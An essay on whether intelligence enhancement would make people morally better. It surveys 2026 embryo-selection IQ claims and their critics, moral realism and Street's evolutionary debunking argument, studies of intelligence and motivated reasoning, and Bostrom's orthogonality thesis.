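# Does greater intelligence make people better? Predicting how enhanced humans would behave

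## The prediction and the steps it rests on

Intelligence enhancement is any intervention that makes a person, or a future person, more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Some people who expect it to work also predict that humans with much greater intelligence would grow morally or spiritually, and so would behave better than people do today. The strong form of this prediction is that enhanced people will be better. The weak form is that they will tend to be better, other things equal, in the way that taller people tend to be heavier. One brilliant and cruel enhanced person would refute the strong form, if it covers everybody, but not the weak form. The problem with the weak form is that other things may not be equal. Enhanced people may well end up with more money and influence than their neighbours, and both change how people behave.

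John Harris, a British bioethicist, expects people who think better about their actions and the consequences to do better on the whole. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants biotechnology to phase out suffering, goes further in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), arguing that a mind with a complete set of intellectual powers, including the ability to grasp what others feel, would be friendly. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters disagrees. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, he answers no, arguing that intelligence has no built-in moral compass and that Christian spirituality ranks love above intelligence.

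Some people who work on the technology also share this hope. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, an essay on whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make human extinction less likely, the blogger tsvibt argues that judgement and wisdom are hard thinking tasks and that even values depend on understanding. tsvibt also argues that if everyone could solve problems better, the moral majority would have better moral opinions and be better at restraining people who depart from them. But tsvibt admits exceptions, since people already hurt each other and sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, and could do more of it with more power.

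### What "better" can mean

Moral judgement is a person's belief about what is right, wrong, good or bad. Moral motivation is how strongly such beliefs move the person to act. Conduct is what the person then does. Moral growth is lasting improvement in all three, which would be hard for one intervention to produce. Spiritual growth is growth in love, selflessness, insight or closeness to the sacred, as a religious or contemplative tradition defines it. Traditions define it differently, so a person can grow by one tradition's standards but not by another's.

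Someone can have sound moral judgement but little motivation to act on it, and so behave badly. Suppose a fund manager runs a brilliant scheme that pays his old investors with his new investors' money. He sincerely believes fraud is wrong and can explain why better than most people. But he wants a house on the coast more than he wants to act on that belief, and his conduct ruins several hundred people. His bookkeeper, who has never thought about ethics and stays honest because she is afraid of prison, behaves better than he does. Thirty more IQ points might improve his arguments against fraud while helping him keep the scheme going for another five years.

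Pearce grants the point for ordinary test scores. He writes that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests, and that they know their victims suffer but do not care. He blames the tests, which in his view leave out the part of intelligence that represents other people's feelings. If "intelligence" already includes feeling another's pain as one's own, it is much easier to argue that intelligence leads to kindness, but the prediction is no longer about what IQ tests measure and enhancement companies offer to raise.

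The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. If clever people give more sophisticated answers to moral dilemmas, that is evidence about their judgement, but it is little evidence about their behaviour, such as whether they cheat on their taxes.

### IQ and its limits

Intelligence, in this debate, is the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by money, strength or luck. Psychologists usually measure it with IQ tests, which are sets of puzzles that test vocabulary, number, pattern and memory. Test-makers try the puzzles on a large sample and scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about two in a hundred score above 130. Strong enhancement means a gain of about 30 points or more, enough to move an average person into the top few per cent.

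An IQ score shows how a person performed on a test relative to other people, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Average test performance rose across generations in the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect, and test-makers had to keep resetting the scale so that 100 remained the average. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects better thinking in general and how much reflects growing familiarity with abstract puzzles.

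IQ scores stop being meaningful at very high levels. tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level it puts at one person in a trillion. That would be an IQ of 205. Fewer than a trillion humans have ever lived, so no test-maker could assemble the sample needed to give such a score meaning. The same essay calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though good enough to work with. Pearce is harsher and regards the general factor behind the tests as a statistical artefact of one culture's examinations.

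The most obvious limit on the moral prediction is that IQ tests don't measure what people care about. They consist of timed questions with right answers.

### What enhancement offers in 2026

Companies already sell one method, embryo selection, with a claim about IQ. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually yields several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Nobody alters any DNA. Live Science (2026) names four firms that offer this service, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight and Nucleus also predict IQ. Prices run as high as $50,000, not including IVF. By May 2026 the firms claimed to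 have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and to have helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

In September 2026 Nucleus launched a set of models called Vitruvian, and its founder, Kian Sadeghi, advertised a gain of 14 IQ points. TGCOM24's *Embrioni selezionati per quoziente intellettivo?* repeated the figure to Italian readers with little change. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) and MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) both point out that 14.3 points is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents choosing at random would rarely pick the lowest. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's technical paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

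Those smaller figures can be reconstructed from the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation). If half of that variance lies between siblings in the same family, the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. Nucleus reports that its score accounts for about 19% of the variance between siblings, so the standard deviation of the predictions is √0.19 × 10.6, or 4.6 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 4.6, or 7.1 points. For the best of five, the multiplier is 1.16 and the gain is 5.4 points.

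The arithmetic is correct, so the remaining doubt is about the 19%. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* put the average gain at about 2.5 points for five embryos and 3 for ten, which is what a score with less than half the spread of the company's would give. Genetic prediction has improved since then, but the 19% is the company's own figure. It comes from about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. "IQ" here means their results on the Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the company adjusted the 19% upward to correct for the test's unreliability.

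Checking the score between siblings was at least the right thing to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores picked up the genes of families who did well for social reasons, an advantage that disappears when comparing two embryos from the same parents. Emily Merchant makes a related criticism in a UC Davis article. Too few people had both a DNA sample and an intelligence test on record, so the researchers behind such scores used years of schooling as a stand-in, which also depends on childhood circumstances.

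Assessments from outside the companies are sceptical. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* reports that a research group judged the scores by the standards for any medical screening test, found the predictions extremely uncertain and estimated the benefit at perhaps a few IQ points. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. A week before the Vitruvian launch, the advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* still described the company as offering predictions of intelligence.

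A couple with five to ten usable embryos could reasonably expect a gain of between 2 and 7 points, though many couples have fewer embryos. Strong enhancement, such as a gain of 30 points, would require far more. If the standard deviation among sibling embryos is 4.6 points, that gain requires an embryo 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and parents would need more than ten billion embryos to expect one.

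Larger gains would require methods that exist only as proposals. tsvibt surveys them as an advocate and warns that the numbers in the essay's summary table are made up.

- Gene editing could in principle produce a child from a cell with a great many IQ-raising variants. tsvibt estimates a gain of 50 points, as follows: a score that explains at least a ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of at least a third with it, so pushing the score up by ten standard deviations should push IQ up by 3.3. The estimate assumes that variants go on adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. Nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that healthy development requires. Editing the brain cells of adults would do less, with an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations.
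- Drugs that people take to sharpen their thinking get a one-word dismissal as too weak.
- Brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, where a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.
- Brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain, running it as software and then improving the software. The slower processes inside neurons, which thinking depends on, remain poorly understood. tsvibt considers this the method most likely to yield a mind with distorted or alien values.

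The prediction about better people mostly concerns strong enhancement, then, and the only product on the market is weak.

### The four steps

Between a higher IQ and better behaviour lie four claims.

1. Greater intelligence improves moral judgement.
2. Better judgement moves people, so that they want to do what they see to be right.
3. Those motives become conduct.
4. The person's good values survive the change.

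The fund manager fails at step 2. Someone who sincerely means to keep a promise but lacks self-control, or works for an employer who punishes honesty, fails at step 3. Step 4 is included because enhancement changes the brain, which holds a person's affections and loyalties as well as their reasoning. Value drift is a change in what a person or society cares about that they did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. A woman who came out of treatment mentally sharper but no longer interested in her children would be an example.

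The four steps can be unlikely to all hold even if each one looks likely. Suppose step 1 has an 80% chance of being true, and each later step has an 80% chance if the steps before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. To be 80% sure of all four, someone would have to be about 95% sure of each step. If three steps have an 80% chance and one has a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold falls to about 26%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the real numbers could be higher or lower.

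The weak form is about tendencies, which shrink over several steps in a similar way. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose intelligence correlates 0.5 with judgement, judgement 0.5 with motivation, and motivation 0.5 with conduct. If intelligence affects conduct only through these steps, its correlation with conduct is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. A gain of 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, would then improve conduct by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a real effect across a population but too small to notice in one person.

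The 41% is the chance that this particular route from intelligence to good behaviour is sound. The remaining 59% is the chance that it is unsound, not the chance that enhanced people would behave badly. They might behave well for reasons outside the chain, such as being more patient, having more to lose or, like the bookkeeper, being afraid of prison. A broken step removes support for the prediction without supporting a different one.

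### Two disputes in moral philosophy

Steps 1 and 2 each raise an old philosophical dispute. The dispute over step 1 is about whether there are moral truths to discover. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, just as it is true that the Moon is smaller than the Earth. Moral anti-realism denies this. If realism is correct, a more intelligent person might discover moral facts that others have missed, as more intelligent people have done in mathematics. An anti-realist has to explain moral improvement in another way. One common candidate is idealised reflection, the thinking a person would do with full information, more time and fewer errors. This raises the question of convergence, which is whether different people would reach the same moral views after such reflection. If they would not, smarter people might only become clearer about their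 disagreements.

The dispute behind step 2 is about how moral judgement relates to motivation. Internalism holds that sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it. Externalism holds that it does not, so a person could know that an act is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. An internalist will say that the fund manager feels some reluctance, which greed outweighs, or that he does not really believe what he says at dinner. An externalist can accept that he believes it and feels no reluctance at all. Internalism supports the prediction less than it may seem to, because the motivation it guarantees can be very weak.

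### What a reliable prediction would contain

A forecast is reliable when it states an outcome, a population and a time span, and when people know how often forecasts of its kind turn out wrong. Nucleus's claim about embryos is flawed but meets part of this standard. It specifies the outcome (a score on a particular reasoning test) and the population (siblings of European ancestry). From the 19% figure, a buyer can see that the prediction leaves most of the difference between siblings unexplained. The claim is specific enough that a watchdog could examine the evidence and find it inadequate.

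"Smarter people will be better" specifies none of this. A more specific prediction might be that people who gain 30 IQ points from gene editing will be less likely to have a fraud conviction by the age of forty than their unenhanced siblings. This covers only one kind of conduct and misses fraudsters clever enough to escape conviction. It also compares siblings, whereas tsvibt's hope is for whole societies and depends on the technology being widely available, so one could be right and the other wrong.

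The error rate is the hardest missing value to estimate, because there are no enhanced adults against whom to check past forecasts. Nucleus began scoring embryos for customers only in 2025, and the oldest children from that service are still infants.

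## Whether greater intelligence would discover moral truths

With no enhanced adults to observe, the case for expecting better moral judgement from them rests on argument and on studies of people as they are now. If moral realism is correct, the argument is short:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. People can discover moral truths by reasoning.
3. More intelligent people reason better, about morality as well as about other things.
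4. So more intelligent people will tend to hold truer moral views.

People who think better find more mathematical truths, so they might find more moral truths too. Morality may differ from mathematics, though, because moral reasoning may have nothing to correct it when it goes wrong, and because clever people may use their cleverness to defend what they already believed.

### The escalator of reason

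*The Expanding Circle* (1981), by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, repeatedly compares moral reasoning to mathematics. Singer likens reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight, because people who start to reason cannot know where they will end up. For example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes once came across a copy of Euclid open at a theorem that he swore was impossible. He read the proof, then the earlier proofs behind it, and was convinced. Similarly, the people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks had practical purposes and did not set out to discover square roots or calculus, but both follow from the logic of numbers.

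Singer thinks ethics began in the same way. Suppose a woman takes nuts that someone else gathered, but objects when others take hers. The others ask why the two cases differ. "Because I gain from one and lose from the other" won't persuade them, since anybody could say it. She needs a reason the whole group could accept, for example that the best warriors deserve more. That reason also binds her, so if her fighting gets worse, she is entitled to fewer nuts. Once people accept that their own interests don't count for more just because they are theirs, they can see that the same is true of their tribe's interests. Singer extends this reasoning to all humans, and then to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

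The weak point is that people can be consistent without going so far. "Everyone may put their own country first" applies to everyone equally, so a nationalist can accept it without contradicting herself. Singer considers an even more selfish rule, that all people should pursue their own interests whatever the consequences, and admits that it is impartial and consistent. He rejects it because a group would have no reason to adopt a principle that could be disastrous for its members. This objection is sensible, but it relies on a concern for everyone's welfare, which is close to what he set out to prove.

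Singer was also not a realist when he wrote the book. He found the idea of moral laws existing independently of living creatures mysterious, and thought that evolution and reasoning explained ethics without them. In a later conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, published on Carroll's website Preposterous Universe, he said that he had come round to a view he took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On this view, people can make rational judgements from a standpoint broader than their own, which gives morality some objectivity. A realist can therefore borrow the escalator, but needs a separate argument that there is a truth at the top. (Steven Pinker has since used the escalator to explain the historical decline of violence, which is a different claim.)

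### Parfit's hope for convergence

The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed more firmly in moral truth. He thought that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. Disagreement worried him because, if careful, well-informed thinkers would go on disagreeing forever, it would be hard to believe that any of them was detecting a truth. In *On What Matters*, he tried to show that the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

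Parfit compared three rival theories of what makes an act wrong. Followers of Immanuel Kant ask which principles everyone could rationally choose for everyone to follow. Contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that the best versions of these theories lead to the same principles, as if their defenders had been climbing one mountain from different sides. He then tried something similar with theories about the nature of morality. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III* recounts his argument that two of his leading critics, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton, nearly agreed with him.

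If Parfit is right, greater intelligence could help resolve moral disputes, because they come partly from people defending poor versions of their theories. But people who agree about which acts are wrong can still disagree about why. In physics, two theories can fit the same observations while giving incompatible explanations, and some philosophers take that as a reason to doubt that either describes reality. Convergence would also be weaker evidence of truth if everyone started with the same distorted values, since people who share a bias will agree with each other. And convergence has been slow. Parfit and his critics were already among the most able people ever to work on these questions, and several of those critics told him he was simply mistaken.

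### Selfishness as a factual error

Pearce takes a different route to moral truth, treating selfishness as ignorance. He argues that other people's pain is as real as one's own, so someone who does not grasp this has missed an objective feature of the world. He thinks ordinary people share this failing with sociopaths to some degree, because evolution favoured creatures who felt that the world centred on them. His model for a cure is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get cut. People with a strong form of it might still do harm by misjudging consequences, but they would find it very hard to hurt anyone wantonly.

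It is a fact that another person's pain exists and hurts, but it is a further, moral claim that this gives everyone else a reason to prevent it. A skilled torturer understands his victim's pain quite well and uses that knowledge to hurt him. Pearce would reply that the torturer understands the pain only from outside and would stop if he felt it. He may be right, but then the torturer would stop because he felt the pain, not because he reasoned better. Pearce lists six components of a complete intelligence. The skills that IQ tests measure are only one, and taking other people's perspectives is another. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect moral improvement from an enhancement that raised IQ-test skills but not perspective-taking.

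### Street's evolutionary argument

Singer, Parfit and Pearce all assume that careful thinking leads towards moral truth. The American philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known argument against this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that if moral truth is independent of human attitudes, careful thinking would not lead towards it.

Street begins with evolution. An animal that took danger as a reason to come closer would soon die, while one that took a favour as a reason to return it would tend to do well. Natural selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than on whole moral beliefs, and these tendencies later shaped what humans believed. If humans had evolved like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not theirs, human ethics would probably look very different. She admits that the details are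 speculative and claims only that the outline is sound.

A realist then has to say how this history relates to moral truth. One option is to say that evolution pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with what is right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. If the realist takes this option, most moral beliefs are probably false.

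The part of Street's argument that matters most for enhancement is her claim that reasoning gives people no neutral way to correct their values, because they always test some values against others. Suppose a woman notices that she cares less about foreigners than about her compatriots, and decides this is wrong because it conflicts with her belief that suffering is equally bad wherever it happens. If evolution distorted all her values, it distorted that belief too. A more intelligent woman would find more of these conflicts and end up with a more consistent set of values, but they could still be wrong.

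The realist can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, much as it favoured those who could see predators. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, in which values evolved because they linked situations to useful responses, as a reflex links a hot surface to a withdrawn hand. Parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived. This explanation does not involve moral truth, and it also accounts for values that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than insiders. A realist who thinks that tendency is mistaken cannot say that it evolved because it was correct.

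### How realists reply

One reply is that evolution could have led people towards moral truths without anyone perceiving them. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune supposes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made people enjoy things that helped them to survive and reproduce, such as food, sex, their children's welfare and social standing, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good, many of the things they value are good for them. If it is not, most human values are mistaken, and Skarsaune thinks a realist should accept that too. David Enoch makes a similar argument that starts from the value of survival.

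This reply relies on a moral belief that evolution probably helped to produce. Even if it succeeds, it shows only how people could be right that pain is bad for whoever is in pain, not whether strangers have a reason to prevent it. Moral growth, as its advocates imagine it, would largely mean giving strangers more weight.

Another reply is that Street's argument would also defeat a view that almost everyone holds. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a set of notes for a philosophy course, gives the common version of this reply. Evolution also shaped human ideas about what counts as a good reason to believe something, so if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons to act, it defeats realism about reasons to believe as well. Yet hardly anyone thinks that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street can respond that false beliefs about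 fires and predators get animals killed, so evolution would tend to favour true ones. It is less clear whether that also justifies trust in abstract standards of evidence.

The reply that most helps the prediction is that evolution discredits only some values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a reason to hold it. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer apply this reasoning selectively. Evolution explains why people favour themselves, so that tendency deserves suspicion. It doesn't so easily explain the belief that we should care equally about everyone, so that belief isn't discredited in the same way. On this view, more intelligent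 people would be better at spotting which of their values evolution discredits.

Singer sees support for this in brain-scanning experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people would throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Greene found that thinking about hands-on killing produced more activity in brain areas linked to emotion. The minority who approved of pushing the man showed more activity in areas linked to deliberate thought. In a 2011 afterword, Singer concludes that the reluctance to push may be an evolved reaction to close-up violence that deserves little weight. He concedes that critics question the results and that brain scans alone cannot prove any moral view. The case for pushing the man still depends on the moral belief that five deaths are worse than one. Rejecting some beliefs because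 of their evolutionary origins also doesn't show that the remaining ones are true.

The dispute continues. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Reason Monolithism* (2023) argues that the realism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoids Street's original argument because it does not rely on tracking, but that a revised version of the argument succeeds against it. Realists have plausible ways to resist Street, but most require them to trust at least a few basic moral beliefs from the start. If those beliefs are roughly right, better reasoning can build on them.

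### What corrects a mistaken moral belief

People who get arithmetic or physics wrong often find out. Singer repeats a story about baboons that keep away from a thicket if four hunters go in and three come out, but lose count with larger groups. A baboon that miscounts may be shot, and an engineer with a false belief about steel may see her bridge collapse. Events test higher mathematics less often, but mathematicians can check a proof line by line and nearly always end up agreeing about whether it is valid.

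Moral mistakes are much less likely to harm the person who makes them. Street remarks that a creature can't run into, fall over or be eaten by the truths that many realists believe in. The Book of Leviticus forbids Israelites to treat their fellow Israelites as slaves, but allows them to own foreigners permanently and leave them to their sons. A family could follow that rule for generations and grow rich, and nothing that happened to the family would show that the rule was wrong.

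People do sometimes correct their moral beliefs, many of which rest on factual claims that evidence can refute. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019) point out in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* that defenders of American slavery claimed that black people lacked the capacity to reason or wanted others to rule them. Benjamin Franklin resisted abolitionist arguments at first, but changed his mind after thinking them over and observing black communities. Better reasoning and better information both helped correct his view, and both would probably help an enhanced person too.

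Argument can also expose inconsistency. Singer quotes the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations before the civil rights movement. Myrdal observed that public discussion forced people to defend their racial views against general principles about all human beings that they also claimed to hold. Many found this embarrassing. But giving up either belief removes the inconsistency, so a racist who notices the conflict could drop the general principle and keep the racism without making a logical error.

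*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes the philosopher Anthony Beavers's remark that more than two thousand years of inquiry have produced no consensus on how to tell right from wrong. A moral realist can answer that the questions are hard and that, until recently, few people worked on them free from religious authority. That could be true, and enhanced people might make faster progress. But if philosophers still disagree because they get no feedback on whether their answers are right, greater intelligence will not provide that feedback.

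### Do more intelligent people judge better?

The evidence about people today seems encouraging at first. In a commentary on the philosopher Joshua May's book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, McAuliffe and McCullough argued that May had conceded too much to the idea that moral disagreement undermines moral knowledge. They think much of the disagreement is between people who reason well and people who reason badly.

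Ian Deary and colleagues followed British children born in 1970. Children with higher intelligence scores at age 10 were more likely at 30 to support equality for women at work and to reject racism, even after the researchers accounted for education. They were also less likely to favour retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Other researchers have linked intelligence to support for same-sex marriage, and to the ability to distinguish moral violations, which harm people, from breaches of convention, which only break local customs.

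These findings show that intelligence is correlated with liberal opinions, but not whether those opinions are true. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to suffer could read the British data as evidence that clever people are more often wrong about punishment. The test of moral and conventional violations has a similar problem. It treats harm as the mark of a moral wrong, so anyone who thinks that purity or respect for authority matters in itself will look confused on it. A realist needs an independent way to tell which answers are correct, and nobody has one.

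The British results could also have a social explanation. Bright children tend to end up with educated friends and colleagues, and may pick up the opinions that are respectable among them. In Britain around 2000, those opinions were fairly liberal. A better test would follow bright children in societies whose educated classes were illiberal. McAuliffe and McCullough concede that counting how many learned people hold a view is an unreliable guide to moral truth, since some of the founders of the United States were ahead of their time in other ways and still defended slavery.

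Studies of moral dilemmas don't fit the escalator well. McAuliffe and McCullough report that more reflective people tend to regard either solution to a dilemma as permissible, while less reflective people insist on one. Reflective people here are those who tend to check a tempting first answer, which psychologists measure with trick questions. If reflection led people to give everyone's interests equal weight, reflective people should insist on saving the greater number. Instead they seem more tolerant of different answers, which could be wisdom or just indecision.

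### Reasoning for one's own side

People also use intelligence to defend what they already think. McAuliffe and McCullough call this perhaps the most pernicious way to misapply intelligence to morality. They note that more intelligent people show more prejudice against some groups, including Christians, corporations and the military. More intelligent people may have different prejudices from other people, rather than none.

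Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions or side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested it on American university students by telling them about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another vehicle in a crash. About 78% said the United States should ban the car when it was German, but about 51% said Germany should ban it when it was a Ford Explorer. The gap was no smaller among students with high scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test that correlates strongly with IQ. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed a range of such experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that myside bias has very little relation to intelligence. Many of the participants were students, who vary less in ability than the general public, so the experiments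 could have missed a modest relation.

Dan Kahan and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed them some invented results. One version concerned a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
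| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, so these patients did better without it. The 223 stands out and can make the cream seem to work, but more numerate people were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants saw the same numbers, but the rows were now cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. The researchers swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured gun control in one version and went against it in the other.

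Participants whose politics matched the correct answer were now more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. The gap was about 25 percentage points among less numerate participants and about 45 points among highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people accepted the quick answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the second half of this result. In a 2021 replication with the analysis fixed in advance, Emil Persson and colleagues found little support for the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample drawn to represent the US population. Some of the apparent bias may also be reasonable, because a person with good grounds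 for a belief ought to look harder at a table that contradicts it.

So I doubt that intelligence makes people more biased, but there is little sign that it makes them less biased. These experiments mostly concern facts about cars and crime, which outside evidence can eventually settle. There is less such evidence on moral questions, so I would not expect intelligence to help more with them. If the pattern held after enhancement, enhanced people would make fewer mistakes about topics like skin creams but might remain just as divided over guns.

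### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason to doubt that intelligence brings good values. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom was writing about artificial intelligence, and the usual example is an extremely capable machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

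The thesis relies on a narrow definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm, who also write about machines, define it as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in many different environments. This definition doesn't imply honesty or modesty. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people expect such traits because they like intelligence and so assume that intelligent agents have other likeable traits. The same habit could make the prediction about enhanced humans seem more plausible than it is. Pearce defines intelligence more broadly, and the thesis doesn't apply to his definition, so he and Bostrom are partly talking about different things.

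If Bostrom is right, intelligence does not guarantee good values. But his thesis is about which combinations of the two are possible, and little follows from it about which are common. Any shoe size could in principle go with any reading ability, yet the two rise together among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. Intelligence and good values could likewise rise together in humans, even if other kinds of minds could be intelligent without having good values.

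Humans share much the same basic motives, so a child born with many more IQ-raising genetic variants would probably still love her parents, resent cheats and want her friends to like her. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that intelligent machines might be moral, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this pattern may depend on human minds and human societies, which machines lack. Enhanced humans would have both, so evidence about ordinary people is a better guide to them than to intelligent machines. Some shared human motives are less desirable, though, such as the tendency to favour insiders over outsiders.

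### If every premise is true

If there are moral truths, reasoning can find them, and 30 more IQ points would make people better at finding them, then enhanced people would hold truer moral beliefs. But a person can recognise a moral truth and not be moved by it. An enhanced person might know more exactly than anyone alive today how much a stranger's hunger should count against the price of her holiday, and still go on the holiday. Singer's escalator concerned the morality that a group of reasoning people would choose together, and he treated what it is rational for any one of them to do as a separate question.

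## Whether smarter people would agree if morality depends on our attitudes

The arguments so far mostly assumed that there is a moral truth for clever people to find. Anti-realists think there isn't, but many of them still think that people can be mistaken by their own standards and that their moral views can improve. On this account, a view is better, for a given person, if she would hold it after idealised reflection.

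In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples of such mistakes. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of helping a distant child, though he sees no relevant difference between the two cases. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Higher intelligence would probably help Giovanni resolve his contradiction, and it might help Alfred realize that his puppy is a robot. It is less clear that it would help Denny or Harriet much.

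Realists also recommend reflection, as a way to discover what is right. For this kind of anti-realist, something is good for a person because she would judge it good after reflection, so there is no separate fact anyone could use to check whether she reflected well.

### Versions of the idea

In an early version from 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth held that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, has no favourites and no stake in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. The account gives a single answer only if all such observers would react alike. Richard Brandt soon objected that they might not, because people with the same facts can respond to them differently.

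Peter Railton, a critic with whom Parfit thought he nearly agreed, started from what is good for one person. In 1986 he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he were fully informed, he would want his ignorant self to want clear liquids, which on Railton's account makes them good for him. For morality, Railton asked what people would have reason to approve if everyone's interests counted equally. He considers this a form of realism because there are facts about what informed people would want. But the requirement to count interests equally comes from his account of the moral point of view, and Lonnie might not care about that point of view however much he knew.

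David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is valuable if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. He allowed that "we" might not cover everyone, in which case different people would have different values. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want her to do it in her circumstances. He expected them to agree, but accepted that if they wouldn't, there are no moral facts.

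Suppose two sisters each gain 30 IQ points, and each comes closer to the values she would endorse on reflection. If Lewis is right, their values could end up further apart than before, so that each sister has improved by her own standards but become worse by the other's. We can predict that a whole society would improve only if something like Smith's convergence holds, or at least if most people's reflection leads in similar directions.

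### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealised reflection to all of humanity at once. He proposed that a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim for whatever humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, wherever their wishes would then agree.

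In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If that belief would grow stronger as Fred matured, and he would look back on his plan with horror, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

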